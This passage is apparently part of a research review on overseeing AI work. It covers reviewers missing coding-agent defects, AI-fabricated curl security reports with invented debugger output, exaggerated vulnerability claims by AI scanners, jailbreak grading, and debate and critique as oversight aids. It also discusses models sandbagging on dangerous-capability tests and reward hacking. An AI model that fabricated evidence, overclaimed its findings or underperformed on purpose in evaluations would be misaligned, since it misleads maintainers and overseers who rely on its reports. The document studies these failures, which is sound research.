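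People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 with the old one, but they did not catch more errors. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The gain came from the right answers, because people rejected two of these with the old interface and none with the new one.

The confidence ratings changed in a more worrying way. With the old interface, people who accepted an answer had an average confidence of 5.05 if it was right and 3.64 if it was wrong. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so people were no longer less confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Asking reviewers to get a second opinion whenever they felt unsure would have caught some errors with the old interface and probably fewer with the new one.

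Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this. They filled in the checklist by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. One participant complained that the ticks made the system seem completely certain. But the study did not compare versions with and without ticks.

Many participants in the test did the task themselves on the web, which could have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so people at work might miss more errors with either interface.

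### A passing test that could not reveal the error

Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. One said test results were easier to review than the code. Others recognized that relying on tests works only if the tests are good.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a hidden defect but passed the checks the researchers supplied in two, and visibly failed those checks in the other two. The researchers told participants in advance that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent questions.

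The programmers left 43 of 71 hidden defects unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases (79 percent), the programmer rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the program had to calculate how much each member owed. Approved charges added to the total, refunds reduced it, and canceled charges didn't count. The agent's program correctly ignored canceled charges, but it also ignored refunds. The invented amounts below show which tests could have exposed this bug.

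| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's program |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a canceled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

The program passes the first two tests, but it would also pass them if it handled refunds correctly. Probability theory makes the point exact:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if refunds work) / P(pass if refunds are ignored)

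A program would pass the first two tests with probability 1 whether its refunds work or it ignores them, so a pass does not change the odds between those two possibilities. A hundred tests like these would not help. A program that ignores refunds cannot pass the third test, so a pass there would rule out this defect. The green ticks from the first two tests are evidence that the program handles charges and cancellations, but not evidence about refunds.

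Nine of 12 programmers fixed the refund defect, the highest share for any task. Only one of 12 fixed the hardest defect, which was in a program that merged overlapping classes in a room's timetable. The program also wrongly merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting then. It handled overlapping classes and classes an hour apart correctly, so a tester had to think of trying back-to-back classes to find the defect.

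### Where the programmers' checks fell short

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the supplied checks, for example by running the program again or asking the agent about it. Their difficulty was choosing a check that could expose the defect and then understanding the result.

| What happened | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| The programmer relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Further checks were general, such as rerunning the given example | 23 |
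| The programmer tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The programmer produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| The programmer recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 cases, the programmer never tested a specific risk. Some programmers asked the agent to check its own code, which left the agent to decide what might be wrong. The last row means that the programmers noticed a few of the 43 defects, so they failed to detect slightly fewer defects than they failed to resolve.

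People were confident most of the time, so the 79 percent figure doesn't mean they were unusually sure of themselves when they were wrong. In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the hidden defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. The average answer was 4.14 out of 5 when they had fixed the defect and 3.49 when they hadn't. Sixteen people fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed. People also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of that extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking finds more defects.

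Participants resolved 28 percent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after the researchers showed them how their three first-round solutions had performed. They made additional checks about as often as before, but more of these checks produced evidence of the defect, and participants interpreted that evidence better. Their confidence hardly changed. The feedback may have helped, but every participant received it, so practice with the agent could also explain the improvement.

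The overall success rate of 39 percent depends heavily on the researchers' choice of tasks, since the rates for individual tasks ranged from 8 to 75 percent. Each task required only one function, whereas real projects are much larger. Participants also wore smart glasses that recorded where they looked. Two-thirds of the agent's programs began with a defect, which could have made people more suspicious than they would be at work. But one participant admitted trying less hard because nothing important was at stake.

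### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected people to check the agent's next piece of work more carefully after a visible failure. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects (50 percent) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when the agent completed one task correctly in between.

The second figure comes from just six people. The difference between the two rates was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive.

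Programmers resolved 39 percent of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a visible failure only made people more careful for a short time, their success rate should have risen above 39 percent and then returned to about that level, but it fell to 9 percent. Seeing the agent succeed after a failure may have convinced people that the trouble was over. These six people may also have been less careful than the others, or just unlucky.

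Across all the later tasks combined, people were no better at resolving hidden defects after a visible failure than before one. This experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a lasting benefit if a company plants obvious failures to keep its reviewers alert.

### Judging the tests themselves

An overseer who doubts the tests supplied can ask an AI model to write better ones, but then someone has to judge whether those tests are right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) examined how well people do this. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's output, and a test fails when the output doesn't satisfy it. In an online survey, 86 Python programmers read short functions and judged AI-written assertions about them.

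Participants accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions but rejected only 49 percent of the incorrect ones. If rejecting an incorrect assertion counts as a hit, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.6, which means they were poor at telling the two apart, and their criterion (c) was about 0.3, which means they leaned toward accepting. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

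Only 10 percent caught the error in one assertion about a function that lists the items two lists have in common. The function correctly returns each shared item once, but the assertion required an item to appear twice in the result if it appeared twice in the first list. A correct program would fail a test containing this assertion, and a developer who trusted the test might then introduce a bug to make it pass.

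Some assertions came with a written explanation, but overall the explanations did not improve people's judgments. Explanations that left out one of an assertion's conditions were the most harmful. People who read these were less accurate than people who read exact explanations, and more confident than people who read none (4.25 compared with 3.99). Like the checklist for Magentic-UI, the incomplete explanations made people overestimate how much they understood.

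This experiment, by Kaufman and colleagues, was much larger than the two with agents, although it used small functions and assertions that older models had written. They found no sign that more experienced programmers judged assertions better, which raises doubts about whether experience protects people. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners resolved 17 percent of hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, but they tested only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

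### AI overseers that rejected correct work

The people in these experiments usually erred by accepting flawed work. Chen and colleagues found that AI overseers made the opposite error, rejecting correct work. They gave five models 19 restaurant recommendations to check, each in a correct and an incorrect version, and analyzed 4,551 judgments. The models saw the user's request, several restaurants and a set of short customer reviews. Each incorrect version recommended a restaurant that failed exactly one of the user's requirements, for example by exceeding the budget.

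The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same but varied the trace that came with the recommendation. Some overseers' prompts had no trace. Others had a four-step summary, a trace with a separate step for each requirement, or a still fuller trace that included an explicit claim to have double-checked one requirement.

The overseers rejected 99.3 percent of incorrect recommendations with no trace and 100 percent with the fullest one. In 98 percent of these rejections, they named the requirement that the restaurant failed to meet. Three of the five models also rejected many more correct recommendations when the trace was fuller, as the table shows.

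| Overseer | Unlabeled reviews, no trace | Unlabeled reviews, fullest trace | Labeled reviews, no trace | Labeled reviews, fullest trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-next-80b | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The labels told the overseer which restaurant each review described. Without them, an overseer might read a complaint about prices and not know whether it was about the recommended restaurant. Overseers gave this reason for about 60 percent of their false rejections, and labeling the reviews eliminated it.

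Even with labels, false rejections increased with a fuller trace. Qwen3-next-80b rejected 65 percent of correct work with labels and the fullest trace, compared with 58 percent with neither. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the overseer objected that one of the requirements had not been confirmed in any review. When a trace contains claims that everything was verified, a model may look for proof of each claim and treat missing proof as a sign of error.

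The other two overseers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were much less affected. Without labels, false rejections rose from 22 to 30 percent for Opus 4.6 and from 26 to 37 percent for Opus 4.7, but these increases could be due to chance.

Qwen3-next-80b, the worst-affected model, had an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it accepted one, so its confidence would not have helped anyone spot its mistakes.

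Chen and colleagues also estimate how much harm the extra rejections could do. Suppose an organization has overseers like these check 500 correct and 500 flawed items without labels. Giving them a detailed trace instead of none would prevent about 7 false acceptances but raise false rejections from 195 to 300. The detailed trace would be worth having only if each false acceptance did at least 15 times as much harm as a false rejection.

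These results do not show that AI overseers are immune to persuasive traces. The review that disproved an incorrect recommendation was always visible among a handful of short excerpts, so overseers could catch every error without relying on the trace. A participant checking Magentic-UI had to find the relevant detail in a long log and many screenshots, and the programmers often had to create the evidence by thinking of the right test. Nobody has tested these AI overseers with errors that were as hard to find, and no people judged the restaurant recommendations. The many judgments also come from only 19 tasks in one subject, so other kinds of work could give different results.

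AI reviewers can be too suspicious even when they see no trace. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of hardware designs. Each pair had one correct and one faulty version, which the models judged separately. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5 percent of the faults, but the share of correct designs rejected ranged from 2 to 59 percent. Traces therefore seem to worsen a tendency some models already have. Two versions of Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected less than 2 percent of the correct designs, so a model can avoid this problem without missing many faults.

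Mahmud's results also suggest that planted errors, such as those in the Chen and Dissanayake studies, may be easier to find than natural ones. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 faults from AI-written code, but only 9 of 504 that researchers had created by making one small change to code that was correct.

The weaker reviewer models falsely rejected fewer designs when they wrote their reasoning before their verdict. Combined with an instruction to trace the design step by step, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 70 to 86 percent. The instruction did not help when the model had to give its verdict first. A majority vote among five answers from the same model did not help either, because all five agreed on at least 93 percent of the designs.

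## Judging how dangerous a model is from what it produces

People who assess danger must judge whether an artifact could help someone do harm. That can be just as hard to tell from its appearance as whether a program does its job, which is what the programmers who checked coding agents' work had to decide. Maintainers of public software faced a similar problem when strangers began asking AI to find security flaws and submitting whatever it produced.

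### A debugger session that never took place

The curl project maintains a free program for transferring data over the internet that has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, game consoles and other devices. From 2019 it ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine security flaws. The rewards were $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

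In May 2025 the curl project received *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), a security report that named a function that did not exist in curl. It also included fake output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program was doing when it crashed. The report looked like the work of a professional, with numbered sections, setup instructions, sample code and a risk rating. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, later said he had "wasted far too much time" on it.

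Like the fabricated test log in the payroll example, this output would have been good evidence if it had been real. Producing a debugger session once took skill and effort, so a maintainer could reasonably assume that whoever sent one had seen a crash. Now that AI can write a plausible session in seconds, maintainers learn little from reading one and have to reproduce the crash themselves, or at least check that the function exists.

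Stenberg's weekly email of May 9, 2025 sorts the 32 security reports that curl had received so far that year. Two described real vulnerabilities and ten described ordinary bugs. Six were "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-written reports, and he suspected that AI had written some of the others.

According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Stenberg estimates that one report in six used to be genuine. When that rate fell to one in 20, the number of non-genuine reports for every real flaw rose from five to 19. Even at 1.5 hours per report, the time spent on them rose from 7.5 to 28.5 hours per real flaw. These figures are rough, because the team doesn't record its hours and some of that time went into fixing ordinary bugs.

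The curl project asked people to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning them did little, since they could open new accounts. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the rewards would stop at the end of January 2026, to remove the incentive to send in invented flaws. The bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg also thought that AI had misled many of the people who sent bad reports, so some of them probably believed what they submitted.

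It is hard to tell whether ending the bounty worked. Reports fell sharply in February, but the project had also switched to a different website for receiving them. It switched back in March, and by then the reports themselves were changing.

### Real flaws with exaggerated labels

Stenberg's weekly email of April 18, 2026 describes a new report arriving every 20 hours on average. Most of the reporters had used AI, and most of the reports were good. The share that turned out to be real vulnerabilities had returned to about 15 or 16 percent, according to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox and many other projects told him they were seeing the same trend.

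Stenberg had become good at recognizing AI-written reports by their excessive politeness, perfect English and endless bullet points. Those features can show how someone wrote a report, but not whether the flaw it describes exists. A maintainer who had learned in 2025 to dismiss anything that read like AI would have rejected many reports of real flaws a year later.

Good reports also take time to handle. The curl project refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. Stenberg considers the experiment a success. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

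The remaining problem was exaggeration. Two scans with Anthropic's tools reported far more vulnerabilities than the curl team accepted.

| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The Mythos report listed all five of its findings as "confirmed," but three were behavior that curl's documentation already described. The team accepted six vulnerabilities from the two scans, all of low severity. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg praises the quality of the later reports because 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, but he calls them "way too eager" to label bugs as vulnerabilities. One of the other four had the problem backward, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

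The number of confirmed vulnerabilities also depends on what the maintainers count as a vulnerability. The curl team had recently decided to treat more of the unlikely problems as ordinary bugs, so the same scan a year earlier might have produced a higher number.

Anyone who judged these tools by the number of vulnerabilities they claimed would have overestimated the danger. Counting only the confirmed ones can lead to an underestimate. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing." But earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, leaving fewer flaws for Mythos to find.

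In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a high-severity flaw in curl, the first since 2023. Anthropic doesn't say which model the scanner uses, so we can't tell from this whether Mythos would have found the flaw. Still, the discovery shows that one disappointing scan of a heavily tested program is weak evidence that AI tools can't find serious flaws.

### Counting answers that help nobody

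Researchers who test a model's safeguards face a similar choice about what to count. They use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which a jailbreak worked.

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that many researchers had counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not explicitly refuse. One earlier paper reported a 43 percent success rate against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the model stopped refusing, but its answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

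Their replacement, StrongREJECT, has an AI model read the request and the answer, reason about them, and give three marks. One records whether the model refused (1) or not (0). The others rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5, which the method converts to a scale from 0 to 1. The final score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does a willing answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.38. A grader that checks only for refusals would count the same answer as a complete success.

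To test the rubric, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 answers to 60 forbidden requests, and took the middle rating as correct. The answers came from four models, including one whose makers had removed its safety training, so that some answers would be truly harmful. The table compares several automated graders with these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one of the models, the last column gives the correlation between each grader's ranking of the jailbreaks and the human ranking.

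| Grader | Average bias | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases overestimated harm by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, so a developer who relied on it might have worked on the wrong ones first. OpenAI's moderation tool rated the attacks as less harmful than people did.

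The likely reason for the reversed ranking is that the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals also tended to lower the quality of the answers most. Souly and colleagues found this pattern when they applied 37 jailbreaks to requests that a model would answer without one, including ordinary exam questions. A grader that measures only willingness will therefore give its highest marks to some of the least useful answers.

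StrongREJECT's low average error overstates how accurately it scores harmful answers, because the average also includes harmless answers that it recognizes correctly. On answers that people rated as at least somewhat harmful, the average error was 0.20. A low average score across jailbreaks also doesn't show that a model is safe. Most of the 37 jailbreaks did poorly, but taking the highest-scoring answer to each request gave an average of at least 0.95 on all three safety-trained models in the study.

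The rubric also gives convincing answers higher scores, which is a problem if a fluent answer is wrong. Souly and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing questions whose answers a person could check online within an hour. Nobody can check a plan for new laboratory work that way, so agreement between an AI grader and human readers might only mean that both gave high scores to convincing writing.

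### Three graders and three different answers

Better graders have not fully replaced the old ones. In October 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues) compared three ways of grading jailbreaks: a search for refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences, and Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, following the StrongREJECT rubric. The tests covered eight types of jailbreak on three small models, with 50 requests each. The average success rate was 68.3 percent according to the phrase search, 20.0 percent according to the classifier and 26.8 percent according to Qwen3-30B.

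For one type of jailbreak, the phrase search gave 96.0 percent, the classifier 62.7 percent and the rubric 2.7 percent. This type ranked first of the eight by the phrase search and the classifier, and last by the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read one model's final answers and found that 31 of 50 only restated the request. A restatement contains no refusal phrase but would not help an attacker.

The classifier never gave a higher success rate than the phrase search, but it was sometimes more lenient than the rubric and sometimes stricter. It recorded no successes for another type of jailbreak, which the rubric scored at 37.3 percent. Nguyen and colleagues did not have people label the answers, so we can't tell from their results which grader is right when they disagree. They also used a different grading model from the one Souly and colleagues tested, so the earlier agreement with human raters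 may not carry over.

Success rates also depend on how many answers the graders see. If each independent attempt has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a jailbreak has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60 percent of the time. Two researchers could therefore report very different success rates for the same jailbreak, depending on how many attempts they count.

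The number of answers per request affects the results even without a jailbreak. When the older model Llama 2 answered each of the 50 requests once, neither the phrase search nor the rubric recorded a success. When it answered each request 100 times, the phrase search recorded at least one success for every request, and the rubric did so for half of them. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

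Some of those successes may have been grading errors, which accumulate according to the same formula. If a grader wrongly counted 0.7 percent of harmless answers as successes, it would report at least one success for about half of all requests after 100 answers to each, even if every answer was harmless. Collecting more answers can therefore make a model look more dangerous both by revealing harmful answers and by adding grading errors, and researchers need accurately labeled answers to separate the two.

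### Novices with AI in a real laboratory

The most direct way to find out whether a model's advice is useful is to have people try to use it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

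Participants worked independently for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together represent the laboratory skills involved in producing a virus. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. The researchers gave participants only a goal for each task, so they had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. They could try each task as often as they liked. The people who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. The models ran without the safety filters that companies normally use, so those filters cannot explain the results.

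Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. The risk ratio, which divides the first rate by the second, was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Two more completions in the AI group would have given that group the higher rate.

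Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. This difference was just short of statistically significant overall, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

In a later analysis that they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because that interval includes both no effect and a considerable one, the main result of no significant difference does not mean that AI didn't help.

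Models had by then beaten experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, but in one task they often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were only about as likely to request the right ones. An observer who saw only how quickly people produced a plan would have overestimated how much AI helped.

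Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it was helping less. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial tested novices who worked alone for eight weeks, so it provides little evidence about experts, teams or people with more time. It is also a poor guide to current models, because companies have released several generations since mid-2025 and users may have become better at getting useful answers from them. The trial still shows that a high score on a written test can't substitute for a trial of this kind, but each trial takes months, and the models may be out of date before the results appear.

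### Poor work that looks like limited ability

A laboratory trial or graded test can show what a model accomplished, but it will underestimate what the model could do if the model works below its ability. Unlike an agent that overclaims by presenting unfinished work as finished, such a model makes feasible work look too hard. If a model did this in a test of dangerous abilities, its developer could conclude that it was safer than it is.

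Suppose a model completes 30 percent of a coding test when the instructions describe ordinary software development, but only 15 percent when they describe a safety evaluation. An evaluator who saw only the second result would have little reason to be suspicious, because 15 percent on a difficult test looks like the limit of a model's ability.

If a model openly refused, the evaluator would at least know that the score did not reflect the model's ability. Without a refusal, the evaluator could give the model the same items under both descriptions and compare the scores, but the scores would not differ if the model held back equally under both.

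## AI critics and opposing arguments as aids to human judges

A rater who can't tell whether a piece of work is sound can ask a second AI model for help. In critique, that model lists faults in the work. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018.

Both methods assume that it is easier to expose a false claim than to invent one that survives scrutiny. Someone defending a false answer has to make it fit all the evidence, while an opponent needs to find only one place where it doesn't. In the payroll example, the agent might defend its program with pages of explanation. A critic could reply that one employee worked ten hours of overtime but was paid for eight, and the manager could check that payslip in a minute. The methods fail if the critic misses the flaw,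 the judge can't check the objection, or an invented objection sounds as convincing as a real one.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find faults in ChatGPT's code. OpenAI researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, describe each bug, and rank several critiques of the altered program. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT through RLHF. Because the programmers knew about one serious bug, they could check whether each critique mentioned it, instead of judging only how good the critique sounded.

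CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63 percent of the time.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false claims. To control this trade-off, the researchers had the model write 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

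reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticized

A larger λ favors longer lists of faults. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more comprehensive critiques than reviewers working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than unaided reviewers.

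In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24 percent of these cases. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT may have found flaws that the first raters missed, but its critiques may also have convinced some reviewers of flaws that weren't there. Separating these explanations would require showing deliberately false critiques to a group of reviewers.

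McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may introduce new biases, and that consistent biases could harm training. They did not test this by training a model on the improved feedback.

### Debates with verified quotations

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers over three rounds, before judges who could not see the story. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement called consultancy.

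| What the judge had | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

The models could quote the story, and a simple program checked each quotation against the text. It marked exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. A debater could still invent a passage, but the judge would see it marked as unverified.

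Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win over a judge. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but made single advisers more misleading. A single adviser with the wrong answer faces no opposition, while in a debate the model with the right answer becomes more persuasive too.

Human judges' confidence was also a guide to their accuracy. When the researchers discarded debate judgments made with less than 75 percent confidence, 65 percent of the questions remained, and judges answered 94 percent of those correctly. Letting judges ask the debaters questions did not help.

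The program could have exposed the invented statistics that fooled one of Wen and colleagues' raters. But it would have verified the quotation about the Belphins, which was genuine. A judge would need an opponent to point out that the quotation didn't support the answer. When human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates chose wrongly, it was usually because the model with the right answer had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations.

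Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which the models can give judges verified evidence. Without such evidence, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to know it was false.

### Weaker results without a hidden text

Later studies, reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), have found that debate helps most when the debaters have information the judge lacks. When judges and debaters had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting AI judges answer alone. Another study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

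Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 507 people and debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. People chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

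Guessing would give 50 percent, so the improvement is less impressive than it sounds. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too few for 57.6 percent to be reliably better than guessing. The debate group also started well below 50 percent, so its score might have risen somewhat even if people had just guessed again. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was far from statistically significant.

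AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the fall was not quite significant. In an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people were right 70.1 percent of the time after debates, while AI judges instructed to adopt human personas were right up to 78.5 percent of the time.

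Developers have also begun to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which this training reduced reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers want. In another study they cite, accuracy on mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Critique resembles a debate that stops after the first objection, and researchers don't yet know how much the later rounds add. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes a useful comparison between judges who see only the critic's opening message and judges who see the full exchange.

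The assumption that truth is easier to argue for has less support. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Arguing for the truth gave the assistant an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answers. Without feedback on their answers, people were persuaded 48 percent of the time by an assistant that had always argued for wrong answers, and 38 percent of the time by one that had always been right. With feedback after each question, the figures were 21 and 67 percent.

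Jones and colleagues tested single advisers, so their results don't contradict those of Khan and colleagues. The single-adviser results suggest that debate needs an opponent or verified evidence to work, because the truth doesn't persuade people on its own.

### Two attempts to help people check an AI's answer

In debate and consultancy experiments, researchers usually assign half the models to argue for the wrong answer. In practice, an overseer often knows what an AI system has concluded and expects it to be right. Recchia and colleagues tested this situation in two studies, with an AI that was right on three-quarters of the questions.

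The first study had 192 participants. Each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, then discussed them with the chatbot GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

Accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent after the discussions, but always accepting the AI's answers would have given 75 percent. People who had read both arguments reached 73 percent and the others reached 69 percent, but the study found no significant benefit from the arguments overall.

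The arguments did make people defer less. Someone who began 50 percent confident in the AI's answer would, on average, have become 83 percent confident without the arguments and 74 percent confident with them. When the AI was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. The arguments also made people's confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy, probably because the AI was usually right and people who had not read the arguments trusted it more.

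The researchers read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the AI had been wrong when asked directly beforehand. In 20 of these, the AI gave the right answer this time. In 40, people noticed contradictions in its replies, pieced together the right answer from several of them, or both. Looking for contradictions wouldn't work against an AI that was wrong but consistent.

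In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. That half averaged 73 percent accuracy and the other half 74 percent. Neither group did better than someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggested questions were likely to help.

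In this study, online research made people more confident even in the AI's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that supports what one already believes. Checking an argument can encourage this bias. If nine of its ten steps are true and the tenth is false, a person who confirms several of the true ones may grow more confident in a conclusion that depends on the false one.

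Confirmation bias may be only part of the explanation. GPT-4 probably got the harder questions wrong, and the web pages available for those questions may also have been misleading. The best test would be to have a randomly chosen group research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Ten people worked without AI and also averaged 73 percent, but the researchers recruited them separately. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than anyone in the main study, while two others scored 50 and 58 percent.

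### An earlier success reconsidered

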